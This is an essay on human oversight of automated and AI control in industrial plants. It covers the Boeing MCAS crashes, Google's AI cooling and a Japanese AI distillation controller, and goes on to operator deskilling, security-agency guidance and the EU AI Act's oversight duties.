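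PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the American road safety regulator, published a newer and much larger analysis, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). It found 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes with automatic braking, but it can't repeat the earlier comparison because every car with automatic braking also had the warning. For crashes in which a car ran off the road, a lane-departure warning alone made no significant difference, while cars that also steered back had 5% fewer. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only 8.5%, so automatic action doesn't always bring a large benefit. PARTS knew which systems each car had when it left the factory, but not whether the driver had switched them off.

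Engineers can also improve an automatic system for every new car at once. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports that the systems prevented 46% of front-to-rear crashes in models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% in models from 2021 to 2023.

The 20% rise in being hit from behind probably occurs because the car brakes harder or earlier than the driver behind expects. A plant trip that protects one vessel can similarly send a surge of pressure into connected equipment, so engineers need to test its effect there too.

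### The 737 MAX

When a sensor is wrong, braking is nearly always safer than not braking, but for some automatic actions neither acting nor holding back is reliably safer. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so it added a function called MCAS that automatically moved the tail's stabiliser to push the nose down. MCAS acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

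*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US accident investigator NTSB, describes three flights on which the left sensor gave a false high reading. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every push, but only partly countered the last few, and all 189 people on board died. On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew apparently switched off the electric stabiliser control, but the aircraft was still so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The electric control was apparently on again shortly before the crash. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

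A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. The captain noticed the repeated movement, switched off the stabiliser control, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for good. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser by hand until they landed. Pilots could therefore take over, but only one of the three crews managed to do so.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement and correct it at once. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the failed sensor that would cause the movement. The test pilots didn't face the sensor failure's other effects, such as a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, which summarises a congressional investigation,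 reports that one Boeing test pilot still took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the problem. Federal guidelines assume four seconds. CBS News adds that six internal reports mentioned the result over several years, but Boeing never told the regulator or its customers.

MCAS was a fixed rule, and engineers could have predicted exactly what it would do with a false reading, but nobody tested the complete failure. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators listed the reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors. The American aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), also identified MCAS's repeated commands and the amount of movement it could order as safety issues. Boeing's *737 Updates* describes a redesigned MCAS that compares both sensors, acts only once, and can't push harder than the pilot can counter with the control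 column alone.

A plant owner can apply the same limits to any automatic action by checking the input against an independent sensor, restricting how far and how often the system may act, and leaving the operator enough control to reverse the action. The owner can usually also stop the plant, an option Boeing did not have with an aircraft in flight.

### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to cool data centres with less energy. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves. They learned some better practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get the same savings without the manual work.

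*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the 2018 version, which controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the one predicted to use the least energy within its safety constraints. That makes 12 decisions an hour, so giving each one the invented plant's 8-minute check would create 96 minutes of review work every hour.

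Google replaced approval with eight safeguards. The AI estimates its confidence in each action and discards the doubtful ones. It checks the rest against constraints that the operators wrote, and the local control system then checks them against its own. The cloud-based AI communicates constantly with the equipment, and the system continuously monitors for violations. If one occurs, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, and does so smoothly to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules can run the cooling without the AI, and operators can override it at any time.

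The AI's confidence is the weakest of the safeguards, because a model can be confident and wrong. The local constraints and conventional rules still work in that case, provided the sensors they use are accurate.

Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range, giving up some savings for safety. Energy use per unit of cooling was still 12% lower at launch than before AI control, and about 30% lower nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase in savings to the growing amount of data. They report no figures for constraint violations or overrides, and a comparison with past years can't separate the AI's effect from that of other improvements. The case is stronger evidence that direct control can work than that it saves 30%.

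### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, let an AI control a chemical process that its ordinary control system could not manage. At its Yokkaichi plant, a distillation column separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Weather changes disturbed the liquid level, so operators had to keep adjusting two valves by hand.

Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* explains that the company approached direct control in stages. The AI first learned on a simulator. Operators then entered its proposed valve settings themselves, while engineers used what they saw to refine the model. The AI moved the valves itself only after that. This is a good use of human approval because it produced evidence for deciding whether the company could later stop requiring approval.

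The AI ran the column for 35 days in early 2022 and then for most of a year. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports no problems during the test, although outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. It also reports that steam use was 40% lower than under manual control and that the same model could remain in use after the plant's maintenance shutdown. However, the later account describes a new version that started after that shutdown, so the evidence that the model works after changes to the plant is weaker than it first appears.

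The plant still has separate safety instrumentation, and staff can stop the AI and return to the ordinary control system. During the 35 days, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could not tell whether an unfamiliar move was good or bad. Operators in that position should be free to stop the AI without asking, since stopping it too late could lead to much greater losses than the steam wasted by an unnecessary stop.

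At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, several AI agents use the same algorithm on a larger and more hazardous process. Yokogawa reports about 5% less electricity use there, along with the savings in steam and solvent, but a detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025.

### Why a learned model should not replace the trip

A year without problems at Yokkaichi is good evidence for letting an AI save steam, but it is too short to justify letting one protect a vessel. If nothing goes wrong in n hours of operation, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. At that confidence level, the 35 days rule out more than one failure every 12 days, and a full year rules out more than one every four months. The plant would have to run for 300 years without a dangerous failure to show by operation alone that such failures occur less than once in 100 years.

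Engineers have other evidence for trusting a simple trip, so they don't need to wait 300 years. The failure rates of its sensors and valves are known because thousands of plants use the same ones. The logic is also simple enough to test completely. An engineer raises the signal past the limit and watches the valve close, and any higher reading will have the same effect.

Nobody can test a learned controller that thoroughly. With 20 inputs, each divided into only 10 ranges, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and a good response to one combination doesn't guarantee a good response to the next. Retraining the controller also makes much of the earlier testing out of date. CISA and its partners advise against using language models to make safety decisions at all.

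A learned model might still detect some dangers sooner than a fixed limit would. The owner can therefore let the model start a shutdown early, while the independent trip keeps its own sensors and acts regardless of what the model does. A mistake by the model then causes an unnecessary shutdown instead of an explosion. If such shutdowns become frequent, the owner should stop letting the model start them, because restarting a plant has its own dangers.

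### Setting limits and checking samples

When a plant stops requiring approval for individual actions, its experts can spend their time on the limits for what the AI can do. At Yokkaichi, the AI keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target. The limits should cover how fast a setpoint may change as well as its highest and lowest values, because a series of small permitted steps can add up to a dangerous change.

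Experts also need to audit a random sample of the AI's actions. Suppose a controller makes an adjustment every five minutes, or 288 a day, and an expert checks 10 of them at 8 minutes each, which takes 80 minutes. If 2% of adjustments are wrong and the expert recognises every error in the sample, the expert has an 18% chance of finding at least one each day and will find about six a month. If the error rate doubled, the expert would find about 12 a month, and the plant would probably notice the increase within a month or two.

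An audit finds errors only after they happen, so it suits only actions whose consequences the plant can tolerate. A random sample will include few of the unusual situations in which the AI is most likely to fail, so it makes sense to also check every case in which the AI reached a limit, an operator stopped it, or the backup took over.

### Taking over after months of watching

If the AI at Yokkaichi stops, somebody has to adjust the two valves by hand again. The operators could do that in 2022 because they had been doing it every day. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves people to handle the situations that designers could not automate, while removing the daily practice that would prepare them. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely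 take control.

Suppose operators have to take over from an AI twice a year, and five crews share the shifts. Each crew would take over about once every two and a half years, usually when something else had also gone wrong.

People who rely on automation may lose mental skills more than physical ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising an instrument failure. An operator may likewise remember how to move a valve but no longer clearly understand why the level is falling.

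Budzyń and colleagues found signs of a much faster decline in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors at random, and patients or workloads may have changed at the same time. The doctors also still performed the procedure themselves, unlike an operator who only watches.

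Operators also can't get current knowledge of the process from practice. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from an AI without warning has no such preparation time, and catching up could take the entire 20-minute deadline at the invented plant. When an AI fails, control should therefore pass first to an automatic system that can keep the plant safe for at least half an hour, and then to the operator.

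Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator where that is impractical. If the AI uses 40% less steam than a person, an hour of manual control uses about 67% more steam than an hour with the AI. One hour a week for each of five crews would take up 5 of the week's 168 hours and raise total steam use by only about 2%.

Those hours should take place in calm conditions, with the trips active, so they won't prepare crews for an emergency. Crews also need simulator training in which the AI stops, a sensor gives false readings and the resulting alarms sound together, because Boeing's tests left out that combination. To prepare for faults that trainers haven't thought of, crews can practise working out what is wrong from the raw measurements, without the AI's diagnosis.

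## What regulators require and who is held responsible

A plant's owner also has to satisfy regulators and, after an accident, perhaps a court. Regulators have written a good deal about human oversight of AI, but very little about how long a check takes or whether it catches errors.

### Advice from nine security agencies

CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partners published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025. The NSA (2025), an American intelligence agency and one of the partners, listed key measures in its announcement of the guidance, including a human in the loop for critical decisions and fail-safe mechanisms to limit the consequences of failures.

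The agencies treat AI that only makes recommendations differently from AI that takes action. Recommendations can go through the plant's existing change-management process, in which staff review and record modifications. This suits a maintenance order but would often be too slow for a recommendation that expires in 20 minutes.

The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because AI may not meet the equipment's strict timing requirements. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI is changing the control logic, they advise owners to add points where a person has to step in, triggered by a safety threshold, another sensor's reading or a change in the plant's state. This is closer to reviewing exceptions than to approving every action. The advice doesn't forbid control without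 a human in the loop, so a closed loop with tight bounds and an independent trip could be consistent with it.

The warning about escalation is a reason for caution with closed-loop control, but it doesn't show that approval would be fast enough. A fault that outruns an operator's attention will also outrun an 8-minute check. The agencies' fallback requirements are more useful in that case:

- Every process that uses AI needs a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control.
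- Owners should set performance and safety thresholds below which a non-AI system takes over.
- Staff should add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to the plant's existing safety and incident procedures.
- Contracts should leave the operator in control of switching AI features off, and suppliers should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. The wording leaves open whether a language model may recommend a shutdown that a person then approves. If the reviewer approves nearly everything without reading it, the model is making the decision in practice, so the answer should depend on the reviewer's measured miss rate.

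The guidance contains no figure for review time or reviewer workload. The agencies' fictional generator project limits data collection to 80% of the network's bandwidth and sets a target of 25% less downtime, but for the people involved it requires only that false alarms be rare enough to prevent fatigue. An owner could follow all of this advice and still have one reviewer who finishes 39% of checks on time.

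### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and most of its duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. It divides responsibility for oversight between the system's supplier (the "provider") and the company using the system (the "deployer").

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The text's only required number of reviewers is two, for biometric identification, and it sets none for industrial equipment.

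The supplier must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but this duty doesn't cover how well they perform. A supplier might try to meet it with a training slide and an on-screen warning, though experiments suggest that people who know an automatic check is incomplete still miss most of the defects it lets through. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty is hard to enforce and that, by focusing on suppliers, it doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. At a plant, the context includes the queue, the night shift and the manager who calls about late decisions, none of which the supplier controls.

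The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the company's own duties when it uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months and tell workers before introducing the system at their workplace. The article leaves the company free to organise its own resources when carrying out the supplier's oversight measures, so the company largely decides staffing levels.

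None of these duties is in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates below come from the text that the non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including a duty to support staff's AI literacy, which the 2026 changes softened |
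| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for listed uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for AI in certain regulated products, and equivalent design rules for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

A private company's existing system is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. New units of a model already on the market before the deadline are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. A company that installs an AI adviser in November 2027 might therefore never have to comply. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change, since suppliers may retrain a model every few months.

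### An adviser may not count as a safety component

AI for critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a safety component. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, gives two other conditions. The system must help to run road traffic, essential digital infrastructure such as large data centres, or a utility that provides electricity, gas, heating or water. The authorities must also have designated the company using it as a critical entity, so the same software falls outside this category at a company without that designation.

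Those conditions come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The Commission's page *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of similar systems that are classified differently. An AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk. An AI that warns a grid control centre of a likely outage is not, because the operator decides what to do and the warning is only one precaution among several. Both systems inform a person who then acts, so the difference seems to be how much the grid relies on that information.

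The more independent protection a plant has, the weaker the case for classifying its AI adviser as a safety component, and without that classification Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act don't apply. It is reasonable to focus the law on AI without such protection, but the Act would then impose no duty to make human approval effective for many of the recommendations that operators approve today.

The July amendments, which postdate the draft guidelines, also affect the classification. They exclude AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, but include any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. An AI that advises on saving steam would normally be excluded, but it could be a safety component if a wrong setting could overpressure a vessel and no trip would intervene.

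The invented plant makes chemicals, which is not one of the listed infrastructure uses. Articles 14 and 26 would therefore apply to its AI only on other grounds, most plausibly if the AI were a safety component of pressure equipment that needs an outside safety assessment. Ordinary process safety law would still apply, including to any claims the plant has made about how reliably its operators respond to alarms.

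A company can also take on the supplier's duties by accident. If it buys an AI sold for saving energy and uses it for a high-risk purpose, it can become the provider and have to meet Article 14 itself. The original supplier must normally help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Buyers should check the contract for that restriction before giving an optimiser any role in shutdowns.

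### Machinery and nuclear plants

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, requires manufacturers to keep a self-learning machine within its defined task and space and to make it possible to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and each record must be kept for a year.

The 2026 amendments moved machinery out of the main part of the AI Act to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and some of its rules on quality management, logs and incident reports. Manufacturers will therefore have to make human oversight possible. The Article 26 duty to assign competent people with authority and support is not included, so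 it will not carry over by this route. Workplace safety law may fill part of that gap.

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The principles build on existing nuclear safety engineering and call for more care when an AI system's failure would have worse consequences or when the system acts more autonomously. They also treat human and organisational factors as part of the design. The paper is not binding and doesn't replace existing rules on operator action. A British nuclear plant would still have to justify departing from the 30-minute rule if it relied on a person to approve an AI's advice ten minutes into a fault. That older rule wasn't written for AI, but it is a much stricter test of human review than anything in the AI Act.

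### Effective review or a named reviewer

| Question | Agencies' guidance | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there time for a full check? | No figure | No figure |
| How many reviewers are enough? | No figure | A number only for biometric identification |
| Are they competent? | Training to check AI output against other sensors | Necessary competence and training |
| Can they refuse? | Points where a person steps in | Power to disregard, reverse or stop |
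| Do they catch errors? | Tests of the AI, not of reviewers | Awareness of automation bias |
| What if nobody decides in time? | Fallback when the AI fails | No rule |

Suppose an electricity company that the Act covers has the invented plant's workload and one trained reviewer on duty, who has written authority to refuse recommendations. The company can answer every question in the right-hand column that carries a requirement, yet 61% of its decisions are late. An inspector could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system under that load, or that the reviewer lacks the "necessary support". The supplier would reply that it doesn't set the staffing, and the company would reply that it is free to organise its own resources. No court can settle that argument under these articles until they apply.

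The wording of the Act requires effective review, but companies will find it much easier to document that they have named a reviewer. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that when firms have to show they meet the competence and authority requirement, they tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Operators of critical infrastructure have one less reason to document more than this because, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they are exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which some other users of high-risk AI must describe their oversight measures.

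### Two critics of human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. He says the policies then make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the person overseeing the algorithm, and both the agency and its supplier can avoid accountability. Johannes Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, makes a similar complaint in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. He says people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it.

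Green would replace the mandate with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. Many accounts of the accident emphasised their error.

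In the invented plant, even careful reviewers could accumulate blame. With one reviewer on duty and unreviewed recommendations held, about 90 wrong recommendations a year would take effect with a reviewer's approval, or 18 each if shared among five people. On the values assumed earlier for the miss rate, no one could have found about 8 of those 18 errors from the control room, but they would look the same in the log as the rest.

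Defenders of oversight mandates accept much of this evidence but draw a different conclusion. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* (McClune, 2026) argues that the person in the loop needs a real job, and that oversight "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after". In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that people in automated systems can serve many purposes besides correcting errors, such as keeping a system running when it fails or giving reasons for a decision. They want lawmakers to specify the person's purpose and regulate the person and machine together. A mandate can also help reviewers because Article 26 places its duties on the company, so a reviewer without enough training or support can cite a legal obligation that the employer has not met.

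Green's evidence also comes from government, where officials often judge predictions about people and may never learn whether they were right. A plant reviewer, by contrast, can check a second sensor or send someone to the pump. Abolishing the mandate could leave nobody with the power to intervene, and intervention sometimes works, as it did when the Lion Air crew switched off the faulty stabiliser control.

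These replies show that human review isn't useless, but they don't justify a requirement that a company can meet just by naming a reviewer and writing a job description. Green seems right that a company should have to show that its review works before relying on it. A public vote on each AI adviser would be impractical for a private plant, but a safety regulator or independent assessor could examine the evidence. To address Elish's problem, that evidence has to include the conditions in which each reviewer worked.

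### Records that would show the review was real

| Record | What it should contain | At the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline analysis | Process safety time, detection and response times, and the slowest checks | 20 minutes, with at most 5 spent waiting if 99% of checks are to finish |
| Staffing basis | Arrival rate, check times, other duties and the worst expected burst | One reviewer makes 61% of decisions late, two make 12% late |
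| Test results | Seeded errors missed by each reviewer, and sound recommendations refused | Results at both 8 and 5 minutes if the owner wants faster review |
| Authority to refuse | The written rule, every refusal and every case where a manager reversed one | Reviewers may hold a recommendation or stop the AI without asking |
| Timeout default | Carry out or hold, with reasons, for each type of action, and how often it applied | Shut down if nobody reviews in time, but do not repressurise a line |

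The owner should date these records and redo the affected ones when the supplier retrains the model, the AI starts covering more equipment or the shift pattern changes. A deadline analysis written after an accident proves little. A rule that lets reviewers refuse recommendations also proves little if the file shows no refusals during a period when the AI made hundreds of mistakes.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to log the AI's inputs and outputs and to give the AI an identity distinct from any human user, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. The plant should also record when the recommendation reached the reviewer, how much time was left, what was on the screen and what else the reviewer was handling. If a reviewer received a recommendation with three minutes left during an alarm flood, those entries would give an investigator reason to look at the staffing before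 blaming the reviewer.

The AI Act requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for rare events. If the plant's AI makes one dangerous recommendation a year, six months of logs will probably contain none. Keeping the logs for several years costs little.

Owners may hesitate to test their reviewers because a lawyer could later use a recorded miss rate of 22% against them. A careful owner may then look worse on paper than one who never tested. Regulators could reduce this disincentive by requiring all owners to run the tests and by treating an owner who acted on a poor result more leniently than one who has no result.

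The number of timeouts is probably the easiest record to leave out. With one reviewer, about 88 of the invented plant's 144 daily recommendations reach their deadline without a completed check. If the plant reports only approvals and refusals, an inspector will see only the other 56, all decided on time by a qualified person.
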